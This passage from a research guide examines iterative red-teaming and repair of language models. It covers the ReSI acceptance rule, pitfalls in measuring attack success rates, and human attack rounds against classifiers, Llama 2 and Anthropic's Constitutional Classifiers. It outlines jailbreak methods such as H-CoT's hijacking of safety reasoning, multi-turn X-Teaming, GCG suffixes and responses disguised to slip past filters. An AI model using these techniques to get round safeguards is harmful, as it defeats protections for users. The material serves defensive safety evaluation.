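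The first condition compares the candidate with the current model, while the other two compare it with the original. *Safin-1.5* (Zheng, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a successor from the same laboratory, explains that if each round could lose 3 points relative to the previous one, three rounds could lose 9. Comparing with the original keeps the total loss on the acceptance test within 3 points.

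The rule is sensible, but it relies on small tests. ReSI usually measures the safety gain on 128 requests, so one fewer successful attack is enough to satisfy the first condition. It measures over-refusal on 50 harmless requests, each worth 2 points, so a candidate can refuse one more of them but not two. With samples this small, chance can let a useless repair pass or make a good one fail. Trying more candidates also makes it more likely that the apparent winner was just lucky.

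In one round of the search with Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuning on JailbreakSkill's attacks worked best in the pilots and cut the ASR to 16% on H-CoT, an attack that tries to hijack a model's safety reasoning. Full training used about four times as many examples, but the ASR was higher, at 26%. The fully trained model also followed instructions correctly on only 92% of the test prompts, 6 points below the original, so ReSI rejected it.

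ReSI may still use a rejected model as a starting point if its losses are moderate. Reinforcement learning from this rejected model lowered the ASR on H-CoT to 4% and raised instruction following to 96%, and ReSI accepted the result. Longer training gave an ASR of 8%. The larger training run also differed in its data mixture and number of steps, so this case does not prove that more data raised the ASR. But it shows why a team should test several versions instead of keeping the one with the most training.

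### Results on four models

Zheng and colleagues tried ReSI on four models. WildJailbreak's test set resembles the training attacks, while X-Teaming differs from them by using several models to plan a conversation with the target and adapt as it proceeds. The table shows results before and after ReSI. X-Teaming's ASR is calculated per goal, over 159 goals.

| Model | Accepted rounds | WildJailbreak ASR | H-CoT ASR | X-Teaming ASR | Harmless requests answered |
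|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.05% → 0.45% | 72% → 4% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 85.15% → 2.60% | 98% → 18% | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.15% → 0.70% | 100% → 0% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.10% → 0.35% | 82% → 6% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

The X-Teaming results are the most important. ReSI did not train on this attack or use it to choose between candidates, yet the average ASR fell from 86% to 31%. Each model had only one full run, but the changes are too large to be explained by the choice of 159 goals. By comparison, four frontier models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Opus 5, had ASRs between 57% and 85%. The results show that training against automated attacks can carry over to a different kind of attack, but they do not show that the repaired models are safer in general.

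The H-CoT results are weaker evidence. ReSI never trained on these attacks, but it used some of them to choose candidates once a model resisted most WildJailbreak attacks. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the requests used for selection overlap with the final test. The tests of over-refusal and instruction following have the same problem.

Results from two other repair methods support searching separately for each model. On Qwen, training with MAGIC reduced the X-Teaming ASR to 17%, the same as ReSI, while A3 left it at 64%. On DeepSeek, A3 did better than MAGIC, reducing the ASR to 57% while MAGIC left it at 97%. ReSI did at least as well as both on every model where the researchers tried them. However, ReSI could test many recipes, and Zheng and colleagues do not report whether the other methods had similar computing budgets.

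ReSI also avoided much of the over-refusal that such repairs usually cause. Qwen and DeepSeek answered more harmless requests after the repair. Ministral and Safin-1 each answered seven fewer out of 250, a drop of 2.8 percentage points. On Qwen, MAGIC had defended against X-Teaming as well as ReSI did, but it reduced the share of harmless requests answered to 92%.

Capability loss varied more across the models. Ministral's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 66.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 73.4% to 70.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broader knowledge test. The acceptance rule did not include either test, so it could not have prevented these losses. The other three models held steady or improved on GPQA-Diamond.

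All four models became slightly worse at following instructions. DeepSeek's score for completing every instruction in a prompt fell from 94.6% to 91.3%. A developer's acceptance test should therefore cover any ability the model must keep.

### What it means when the search stops

According to Zheng and colleagues, the search ended for each model when no candidate in the next round passed. X-Teaming was still succeeding on 17% to 43% of goals, so the end of the search does not mean that the models had become as robust as possible.

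One reason for stopping may be that the acceptance test could no longer measure progress. When fewer than 5% of WildJailbreak attacks succeed, ReSI measures the safety gain on 50 H-CoT requests instead. All four models were below 5% in the final tests, and none of the 50 H-CoT requests succeeded against DeepSeek. If another round had used the same requests, no DeepSeek candidate could have improved on that result, however well it resisted other attacks.

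The limits on over-refusal may also have helped stop the search. Ministral and Safin-1 had already lost 2.8 of the 3 points allowed, at least on the final test. A further repair could have made them safer and still failed because it caused a few more refusals. In that case, the search stopped because of the limit the developer chose, and a looser one might have let it continue.

Every round used the same three attack methods, the same kinds of repair and the same small number of revisions. GPT-4o, which chose the revisions, is an old model, and a current one might find better recipes. Zheng and colleagues suggest letting the system improve its revision methods by learning from earlier rounds. The default settings stop the search after three rounds, which is how many DeepSeek completed, so DeepSeek's stopping point is especially hard to interpret.

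Safin-1.5 shows that the result depends on the starting model. The laboratory first moved hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking into removable parts of Safin-1, gave the model more general training and then applied ReSI. With those parts removed, X-Teaming succeeded on 32% of goals, compared with 43% when ReSI started from the ordinary Safin-1. But H-CoT did better against the new version, with an ASR of 14% instead of 6%, so neither version was safer on every test.

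Safin-1.5 also lost more helpfulness in becoming safer. The share of harmless requests it answered fell from 95.2% just before ReSI to 86.8% afterwards, while the four frontier models answered at least 98.8% of the same requests. Its score for following every instruction in a prompt fell from 92.6% to 87.1%.

*Safin-1.5* describes the loss of compliance as small because it compares the final model with the original Safin-1, which had answered 88.4%. The loss is 1.6 points relative to that model, but 8.4 points relative to the model that entered the loop. Only the first figure is within a 3-point limit, so a developer needs to choose the reference model before training starts.

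When a search stops, the team should check which condition the candidates failed. If the acceptance test has no successful attacks left, a larger test or a new kind of attack may restart the search, and this is a good time to ask people for new seeds. If attacks still succeed but every repair causes too many refusals, finding more of the same attacks is unlikely to help. The team may then need a different training method, better harmless lookalikes or a filter.

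## How to measure robustness from one round to the next

An acceptance test like ReSI's checks whether a candidate beats the current model on one set of attacks. Progress over several rounds is harder to judge, because the attacks change along with the model. If the ASR falls from 20% in one round to 10% in the next, the model may be more robust, the attacker may be weaker, or the attacks may resemble ones the model saw in training.

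### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

The choice of attacker alone can change the ASR several-fold. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), eight attacker models tried to make Llama 3.1 8B give answers unfaithful to the source material. The ASR ranged from 2.5% with the weakest attacker to 10.3% with the strongest. A team that used the strongest attacker in one round and the weakest in the next would report a fall of about three quarters, even if the target model had not changed.

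An attacker's prompts can also become less varied during training, as in Tava's experiments. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker that trained alone ended up using only a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. Once the target model learns to refuse those themes, the ASR drops, even if every other weakness remains.

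*The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, warns that models come to look safe on fixed benchmarks because developers defend against the known attacks and the test prompts leak into training data. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, keeps its jailbreak prompts secret partly for this reason.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) adds that a developer can train a model to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, even if the request inside is harmless. Three of the eight open models tested gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain words. These models may have recognized the jailbreaks, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests.

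The benchmark's main measure is how much the share of unsafe responses rises when testers add jailbreaks to plain requests. The average rise was 19.8 percentage points in the October 2025 release and 7.57 points in the release a year later. The models, seeds, attacks and judge had all changed, so Maple and colleagues do not treat the difference as evidence of safer models. For the three smaller models in the new release, the rise was about 21 points, close to the earlier average.

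### Four measurements

**Re-running old attacks** takes little work and shows whether earlier repairs still hold, but it shows almost nothing about how the model handles new attacks. Some of the apparent improvement may also be luck, because any test set of past successes can include attacks that passed a single trial by chance. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that the attack success rate (ASR) can drop sharply under a stricter rule based on ten repeated trials, which removes these attacks.

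The team should re-run the saved attacks on both the old and the new version. Suppose 100 attacks originally succeeded, and in the re-run 70 succeed against the old version and 40 against the new one. The repair has lowered the attack success rate on these attacks by 30 percentage points. Comparing the new result with the original 100 successes would overstate the drop as 60 points.

**Held-out human attacks** make versions easy to compare because each version is tested on the same set, and they may include ideas that the attacker model would miss. However, their writers did not know the current defence, so the attacks are not tailored to it. The set also becomes less independent each time the team uses its results to choose between repairs.

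**Fresh attacks on the new version** come closest to what a determined attacker would do. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that fixed disguises, such as encodings and templates, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in campaigns of 50,000 attempts. A method that searches for better attacks as it goes had an ASR of 5.0% against Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1, though it makes several tries at each goal. Results depend heavily on the attacker's skill and effort, so the same attacker should spend the same effort on the old version too.

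OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show how much these measurements can differ for a single model. None of the human attacks from the 2025 prompt-injection contest worked, apart from one that the judge had misgraded. Fresh attacks by GPT-Red in the same scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time. But GPT-5.6's success rate as a defender ranged from just over 50% to 89% on GPT-Red's strongest saved attacks and on datasets and a whole domain that OpenAI had kept out of training. Testing with the human attacks alone would have missed these weaknesses. OpenAI chose these harder tests deliberately and some of the labels were wrong, so the lower figures do not predict how the model would perform in ordinary use.

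**Violations found per hour of expert work** measures how much effort an attacker needs. Meta used a measure of this kind for Llama 2 in 2023. It remains informative when nearly every attempt fails, but it depends on who the experts are. They may speed up as they get to know the model, or slow down once they have used their best ideas. The team should count distinct violations, since an expert can repeat one working trick many times in an hour.

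Hourly rates are also imprecise when the counts are small. Suppose experts find 12 violations in 40 hours before a repair and 6 in 40 hours after it. The observed rate has halved, but if the violations are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the new rate runs from about 19% to 133% of the old one.

It helps to plot the running total as well as the average. OpenAI did this for attacker models on ten data-theft tasks, using the attacker's output instead of hours. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks, a difference that would not have appeared in a short test.

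### Testing every attacker against every version

A table of results for each attacker against each model version can separate improvements in the attackers from improvements in the models. In this invented example, a team has trained model 2 on attacks from attacker 1, and model 3 on attacks from attackers 1 and 2. Each attacker then makes 1,000 new attempts against each model, with the same goals, budget and judge. An outside attacker, whose attacks are never used for training, does the same.

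| Attacker | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| Attacker 2 | 42% | 29% | 13% |
| Attacker 3 | 50% | 38% | 28% |
| Outside attacker | 35% | 31% | 27% |

The rows show that the model improved, since every attacker does worse against later versions. The columns show that the attackers improved too, with ASR against model 1 rising from 30% to 50%. If the team tested each model only against the attacker from the same round, these improvements would nearly cancel out. The team would see ASRs of 30%, 29% and 28% and might conclude that three rounds had achieved nothing.

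The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose attackers 1, 2 and 3 succeeded 30%, 18% and 8% of the time, respectively, against each of the three models. The same-round success rate would fall from 30% to 8% even though the model had not changed.

The outside attacker gives the more cautious estimate of the model's progress. Its ASR fell by 8 points, compared with 24 for attacker 1, whose attacks the developer had trained on. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that a defender was relatively robust against the attacker it had trained with, as the researchers expected. Such a result is not evidence of general robustness.

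OpenAI made a real table of this kind from successive versions of an attacker and a defender in self-play. Later attackers were better against nearly every version of the defender, so they had not just adapted to the latest one. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender.

Each cell in the table needs new attacks, not ones replayed from another model. OpenAI trained an early attacker against nine fixed models and replayed the attacks that succeeded against one model on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, so a table filled with replayed attacks could make the attacker look weaker than it is.

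One outside attacker may not be enough, either. The faithfulness study also tested Llama 3.1 70B. Six of the eight attackers did better against the 8B model and two against the 70B model, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. The average ASRs were nearly identical, at 5.5% and 5.4%. A team with only one attacker could have concluded that either model was safer, depending on which attacker it used.

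### Why the attack has to get stronger

An attack of fixed strength eventually stops finding anything. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025, first posted in 2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues repeatedly attacked and retrained models ranging from 7.6 million to nearly 12 billion parameters. Most were classifiers for tasks such as identifying spam. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so there was little doubt about which attacks had worked.

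The main attack, GCG, adds a usually meaningless string of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the text. It uses the model's internal calculations to improve the string step by step, and more steps make the attack stronger. In each round, the researchers added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples, a mix of pool examples and ordinary data.

They raised the number of steps $k$ from about 8 to 64 over the course of training:

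$$k=8+\frac{r}{R}(64-8)$$

Here $r$ is the current round and $R$ is the total number of rounds, so the fourth attack in an eight-round run had 36 steps. Howe and colleagues explain that a fixed attack "struggles to succeed at all" in later rounds. It then produces no failures to train on, and it cannot be used to distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one, since both have an ASR near zero. ReSI's small H-CoT test reached the same limit with DeepSeek.

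The researchers tested the early rounds with an attack of 128 steps, twice the maximum used in training. After five rounds, the attack success rate had fallen from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. The models had become more robust even to a strong attack.

But the retrained models still gave way as the attacker used more computing power. For models without this training, Howe and colleagues fitted the relationship with a straight line on logarithmic scales:

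$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

Here $\rho$ is the ASR, $\kappa$ is the computing power used for the attack, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and task. When the ASR is low, it grows roughly in proportion to $\kappa^a$. If $a$ were 0.5, for example, four times as much computing power would raise an ASR of 1% to about 2%. A single ASR is one point on this curve, so it doesn't show how quickly the ASR would rise if an attacker used more computing power.

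The attacker had the advantage at every model size studied. When the developer doubled the computing power spent on adversarial training, the attacker could maintain a 2% attack success rate with less than twice as much computing power as before. This advantage was smaller for larger models, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

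An attack's position in the text can matter as well as its strength. In a spam test, models that had learned to resist a string at the end of the text did not reliably resist one at the start. The study's exact figures are a poor guide to current chatbots, because most of the models were small classifiers and the attacks were unlike ordinary language. But any developer can make the mistake of continuing to test with an attack that no longer works.

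A practical solution is to test at two budgets. Using the old budget allows a comparison with earlier rounds. Testing both the old and the new version at a larger budget checks whether the improvement holds against more effort.

### More search finds more failures

The number of failures a team finds can also rise even when the model hasn't changed. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, searched for failures in small language models without repairing them. He had trained some of them with automatic scores for one of three faults: offensive language, leaked personal information or badly formatted Python code.

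The search started with human-written prompts. Korbak scored each prompt by how badly the target model responded to it. He then drew four prompts, favouring those with high scores, and showed them to InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, which wrote 20 more. He repeated these steps ten times and ran ten separate trials for each model and fault.

The result was an average misalignment score for all prompts collected so far, not an attack success rate (ASR). For every method of training with feedback, the score kept rising, with no clear plateau after ten steps. Since the average included earlier prompts, the new ones must generally have been more effective than the earlier ones.

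The models still differed in robustness. For personal information, one model had received feedback throughout its initial training and another only towards the end. The search found weaknesses in both, but it needed ten steps to push the first model to a score that the second reached after one.

A team that discovers 30 new failures in its fifth round should run the same prompts on earlier versions of the model before concluding that the latest repair caused the failures, because the weaknesses may have been there from the start.

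Korbak's models are now very old, but newer work supports the main point. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) tested medium-sized open models on 400 harmful prompts. Most prompts eventually succeeded when each was tried about 10,000 times. The ASR did not follow a fixed power law as attempts increased, so results from a few attempts don't reliably predict results from thousands.

ASR also depends on how the attacker uses its attempts, so the number of attempts alone doesn't fully describe a test. OpenAI compared independent attempts with attempts in which the attacker could see earlier results and revise. For the same number of queries, revising gave a higher ASR, and the advantage was greatest with many queries.

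### Is a fall from 8% to 5% real?

Suppose a team makes 500 fresh attacks on the old model and another 500 on the new one, and the two sets are independent. Forty succeed against the old model (8%) and 25 against the new one (5%). The 95% interval for the fall is

$$0.03\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.08\times0.92}{500}+\frac{0.05\times0.95}{500}}\approx0.03\pm0.0305,$$

or about −0.05 to 6.05 percentage points. The data are compatible with a very slight deterioration, no change or an improvement of six points, so they do not settle whether the model improved. They do not show that the repair failed either.

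With 1,000 attacks on each version and the same rates, the interval would be 0.8 to 5.2 points. The team would need about 1,060 attacks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 8% to 5%. It would need more if many attacks were variations on the same seeds, because of the design effect.

Running the same attacks on both models can give a more precise answer. Suppose 20 of 500 held-out attacks succeed against both models, 20 succeed against only the old one and 5 succeed against only the new one. The rates are again 8% and 5%, but the interval for the difference is now about 1.1 to 4.9 points, because the difference depends only on the 25 attacks whose outcome changed. This is good evidence of improvement against that kind of attack, but fresh attacks are still needed because they can exploit any new weaknesses in the repaired model.

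A measured ASR of zero needs an interval too. If all 500 attacks fail, the true ASR could still be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100,000 similar attacks would produce about 600 successes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines rare failures and warns that small evaluations make comparisons unreliable. None of these intervals accounts for a judge that makes more mistakes on one version than on the other.

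### What to report

A precise ASR can still be misleading if the model answers fewer prompts than before. In the study of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 looked considerably more robust than Fable 5.1 against the adaptive search. But Fable 5 answered only 56.1% of the matched adversarial prompts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among the prompts each model answered, the ASRs were closer, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1.

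Refusing a harmful request is real protection, so the original ASRs still matter. But the difference is a reason to check whether the more cautious model also refuses harmless requests.

A report on a round should state:

- **The target:** the exact version of the model, its settings, and whether its filters were on.
- **The attacks:** where they came from, how many seeds they derive from, and whether the developer trained on anything similar.
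- **The attacker and its access:** who or what made the attacks, what they knew about the defence, and whether they could see the model's responses, the judge's verdicts or the model's weights.
- **The attempt budget:** the number of attempts per goal and turns per attempt, whether the attacker could revise, and the hours or computing power used.
- **The definition of success:** what counted as a failure of the model, and whether the ASR is per attempt or per goal.
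- **The judge:** its error rates against human labels, given separately for each model version and type of attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.
- **The comparison:** how the previous version did against the same attacker with the same budget, with an interval for the difference.
- **The side effects:** over-refusal on harmless requests, including ones that resemble the attacks, and any loss of other abilities.
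- **The gaps:** the harms, languages and kinds of attack that the team did not test, and any goals that the attacker model refused to pursue.

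## Rounds driven by human attackers

Developers rarely publish that much detail about each round. Some of the best-controlled results come from older experiments in which people attacked successive versions of a small classifier. The classifiers are out of date, but the experiments still help to work out why a success rate fell.

### Build it, break it, fix it

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained a classifier to detect offensive messages and asked crowdworkers to get past it. They built it on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and trained the first version on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers earned a point for each message they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe, up to five points per round, with two tries for each point.

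After collecting 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers retrained the classifier on all the data so far and repeated the process. Over three rounds, the workers' average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then to 1.6. Their attacks also became subtler, with less swearing and more negation.

As a control, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. The table compares the original classifier with one trained on these messages and one trained on the 3,000 attacks. The scores are F1, and higher is better.

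| Test set | Original | Trained on ordinary messages | Trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks from round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Attacks from round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Attacks from round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The original classifier's scores are zero by design, because an attack counted only if it beat that classifier. Training on ordinary messages helped less and less against later attacks, so the improvement did not come just from having more data. But the attack-trained classifier had seen other attacks from the same three rounds, so the workers' falling scores are better evidence of how well the training works against new attacks. Training on attacks also caused more false alarms. On the Wikipedia comments, the share of flags that were correct fell from 85% to 71%.

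The researchers then let workers reply within a conversation, where a sentence that looks harmless on its own can be cruel. The average score rose to 2.89, even though the classifier had by then trained on all three rounds. The true rise may be larger, because the paper also reports that 76.8% of these messages got past the classifier, which would imply a score of about 4.7 with two tries per point.

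Fixing this weakness required both new examples and access to the conversation. After retraining, a classifier that could read the conversation had an F1 score of 66.4, compared with 59.0 for one that saw only the reply.

### When the attackers and their instructions change

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran four rounds against a hate-speech classifier. In each round, twenty trained annotators wrote about 10,000 entries, some hateful and some harmless, and tried to get the classifier to mislabel them. The researchers tested all four versions of the classifier on the same entries from the last round.

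| Version | Error rate on new entries in its own round | F1 on the round 4 test set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 60.9 |
| 2 | 34.3% | 60.9 |
| 3 | 27.8% | 74.8 |
| 4 | 27.7% | 76.0 |

The error rate fell most between versions 1 and 2, but version 2 did no better than version 1 on the common test. Version 2 had learned to handle the first round's entries, but this did not carry over to the harder ones that annotators wrote later. The task had also changed, because from round 2 annotators wrote half the entries by making small edits to existing ones, without seeing the classifier's verdict.

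Between versions 2 and 3 of the classifier, the error rate fell by only 6.5 points while the F1 score rose by 14. Vidgen and colleagues explain that annotators were becoming more skilled, so the error rate understated the classifier's progress. They had also told annotators to draw on real hateful content from round 3 onwards. A team that looked only at error rates would have misjudged which repair helped most.

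The classifier had also partly learned the annotators' habits. Its performance dropped substantially on entries from annotators whose writing was not in the training data, so the researchers took about half of each test set from such annotators.

### Twenty rounds with two comparison groups

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran a much longer experiment. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. They chose ten passages from old books, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Three separate groups of crowdworkers wrote true and false statements about them:

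- **No model.** Workers simply wrote statements, as in ordinary data collection.
- **Fixed model.** Workers saw a classifier's answer to each statement and earned a bonus for fooling it. The classifier stayed the same throughout.
- **Updated model.** Workers had the same bonus, but the researchers retrained the classifier after every round on all the statements from this group.

Each group wrote 550 statements per round, or 11,000 over 20 rounds. Other workers then labelled the statements without seeing the original answers, and the researchers discarded any that caused too much disagreement. This left 7,684 statements from the group with no model, 7,102 from the fixed-model group and 6,911 from the updated-model group.

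The researchers trained a classifier on each of the three sets and tested the classifiers on nearly 1,000 statements written by experts. The experts had no model to fool, so the test did not favour either adversarial group.

Ordinary data was best after the first four rounds, but its advantage then disappeared. After 20 rounds, training on updated-model data gave 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary data. The best classifier trained on updated-model data answered 84.4% of the test correctly, while people averaged 93.2%. Its error rate of 15.6% implies a rate of about 21% for ordinary data. Fixed-model data came in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. Trying to fool a model therefore helped even when the model never changed, and updating the model helped further.

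The researchers suggest that varied, difficult examples are hard to learn from in small numbers and that the benefit comes with more of them. Because the number of rounds and the amount of data grew together, the experiment can't show whether four much larger rounds would have worked as well as 20 small ones.

Examples written against updated models cost about twice as much as ordinary ones because they took longer to write and check. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value, because accuracy with ordinary data had levelled off early.

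The fixed-model group also helps show whether the attackers were getting worse. Its success rate stayed roughly constant over the 20 rounds, while the updated-model group's fell. Both rates should have fallen if workers had generally been running out of ideas or patience, so the difference is good evidence that the updated classifier was becoming harder to fool. However, each group had more than 100 workers, so individuals may not have taken part for long enough to get tired.

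The updated-model group's statements were also somewhat more varied. In samples of equal size, they contained about 10% more distinct word pairs than the ordinary statements, but they were about 20% longer, which could explain the difference. Whole statements also overlapped less with each other, so the gain in variety was probably real but small.

### From language inference to safety

The experiment provides direct evidence about how to collect training data for a reading task, but it bears on safety only indirectly, partly because the expert test measured average accuracy on fair questions. A safety team also needs to know whether a determined attacker can find a single serious failure, and a model can improve on average without becoming much harder to break.

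The workers' falling success rate is closer to a measure of robustness, but it comes from an unusually narrow setting. The classifier had about 700 training examples for each of ten passages, and no developer could collect that many for every subject that chatbot users raise. The correct answers were also fairly clear because the researchers discarded disputed ones, whereas people disagree more about whether a response is harmful.

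The improvement did not extend to other passages. On two outside tests of language inference, classifiers trained on any of the three sets did about as well as the starting classifier. The data did help a newer classifier on the original ten passages, but the advantage over ordinary data shrank from 26% fewer errors to 16% fewer.

The most useful lesson for a safety team is probably that a comparison after two or three small rounds might lead it to abandon attack data that would have helped later. No one seems to have repeated the 20-round comparison with a current chatbot, so this remains a reasonable guess.

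### Attacking old and new versions without knowing which

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) controlled for changes in the attackers more directly. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, trained a classifier to stop a story generator from writing that any character was injured. They hardened it in three steps, using attacks written by hand, GPT-3 paraphrases of those attacks, and attacks that people wrote with the help of a tool. The tool highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

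AI-expanded examples need checking. GPT-3 paraphrased about 1,500 handwritten training examples into 12,500, but people judged only 21% of the new ones to contain an injury, compared with 46% of the originals.

To compare the classifiers, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor one version to attack each day and did not reveal which it was. Tiredness and growing skill should therefore have affected the old and new versions about equally. These are the average times per successful attack:

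| | Original classifier | Hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Hardening roughly doubled the effort an attacker needed. But attacking the hardened classifier with the tool took only six minutes longer than attacking the original without it, so a better attacker could cancel most of the gain.

A test on ordinary story continuations would not have shown the improvement, because each version of the classifier failed to flag only two or three of the 2,447 injurious ones. Attacks on the hardened classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that most of its weaknesses predated the hardening.

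The contractors' later successes tended to be more borderline, with injuries that the text implied but did not describe. Despite this apparent progress, the researchers could still construct attacks with direct injuries by using different tactics. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* explains that the original aim was a system that never produced an injurious continuation, as far as anyone could tell. The project did not achieve this, even on a task chosen for its simplicity.

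### Llama 2's hourly rate

Meta's figures for Llama 2 come from a real chatbot but lack this kind of control. According to *Llama 2* (2023), more than 350 people red teamed the model, including employees, contractors and specialists in subjects such as cybersecurity and election fraud. They attacked new versions over several months, and Meta used their conversations to train later ones.

For each exercise, Meta calculated the average number of prompts per person per hour that triggered a violating response. On the 7B model, the smallest in the family, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds.

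Meta also re-ran prompts that had succeeded in earlier exercises, and each new version rejected 90% of them on average. As with Phi-3, this mainly shows that the repairs fixed known failures. If a single repair had also reduced success with new prompts by 90%, the hourly rate would have dropped from 1.8 to 0.18. It was still 0.45 after several repairs, so the model's resistance to old prompts was probably a poor guide to its resistance to new ones.

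Tester fatigue could explain part of the fall in the hourly rate. If fatigue had halved the testers' productivity, they would have found only 0.9 violations per hour even in the old version, and the repairs would account for a halving of the rate instead of a fall of three quarters. Growing skill would have had the opposite effect. In its account, Meta does not say whether the same people took part throughout or how long they worked.

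Changes in testers' tactics are harder to interpret. Testers of early versions could often get harmful material by asking for a song or a story, and Meta used such findings to improve the model. If testers then had to use slower methods, the lower rate reflects real progress. But if Meta asked them to hold longer conversations or test more difficult subjects, the rate could have fallen even if the model had not improved.

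The difficulty of jailbreaking a model can depend heavily on the type of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. Each of Meta's testers worked in a team that focused on one type of risk or attack, so a different mix of teams could have changed the average considerably.

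Over-refusal may have contributed too. Llama 2 refused more harmless requests as Meta added safety data, although it still rarely did so on ordinary prompts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) similarly reports that the model hardest to attack often seemed harmless because it gave evasive answers.

The repairs probably made Llama 2 harder to attack, since the fall was large and the controlled experiments also suggest this. The fourfold figure is much less certain. Meta could have tested it by giving people old and new versions at random without telling them which was which, as Redwood did.

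### Human rounds in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests also suggest that people need more effort to break newer systems. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. But UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports this rise only for certain models and types of harm, and the testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 people who could refine their attacks succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the target model's extra training and 11.7% after it.

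The most detailed recent series comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced filters against universal jailbreaks, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four successive systems. Outside testers could earn tens of thousands of dollars for getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a high-risk flaw when a single attack obtained answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

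| System | Queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the prompt and response together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, with a larger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Check of the model's internal activations, with a larger filter for suspicious cases | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

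The change after the first system resembles Dinan and colleagues' fix for conversations. Attackers had learned to disguise responses so that they looked harmless on their own, and the new filter could evaluate them in context. None of the later systems refused ordinary traffic more than the first did, so over-refusal does not explain the lower rates.

The number of flaws is small, however. Together, the three later systems had eight flaws in about 993,000 queries, a rate 43% of the first system's. If the flaws are independent, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 18% to 104%, which just includes 100%, or no improvement. A single flaw is far too little evidence that the last system was better than the two before it.

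The test conditions also changed. Anthropic used three different Claude models behind the filters. Before testing the third system, it replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave testers the scoring guides, which should have helped them. It also stopped charging their queries against a limited credit. Testers may then have made more attempts with each idea, which would lower the number of flaws per query even if the filters were no stronger.

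In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, attackers found one high-risk flaw in the last system and no universal jailbreak. Attackers in the bounty programme had also found no universal jailbreak in the third system, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

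## Rounds driven by an attacker model

Meta's rounds of human red teaming on Llama 2 took several months and more than 350 people. To shorten the cycle, *MART* (multi-round automatic red teaming; Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses an attacker model to write the new attacks in each round. The method combines human seed prompts, AI expansion and model hardening in one loop. People still write the seeds and rate the final result.

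### How MART works

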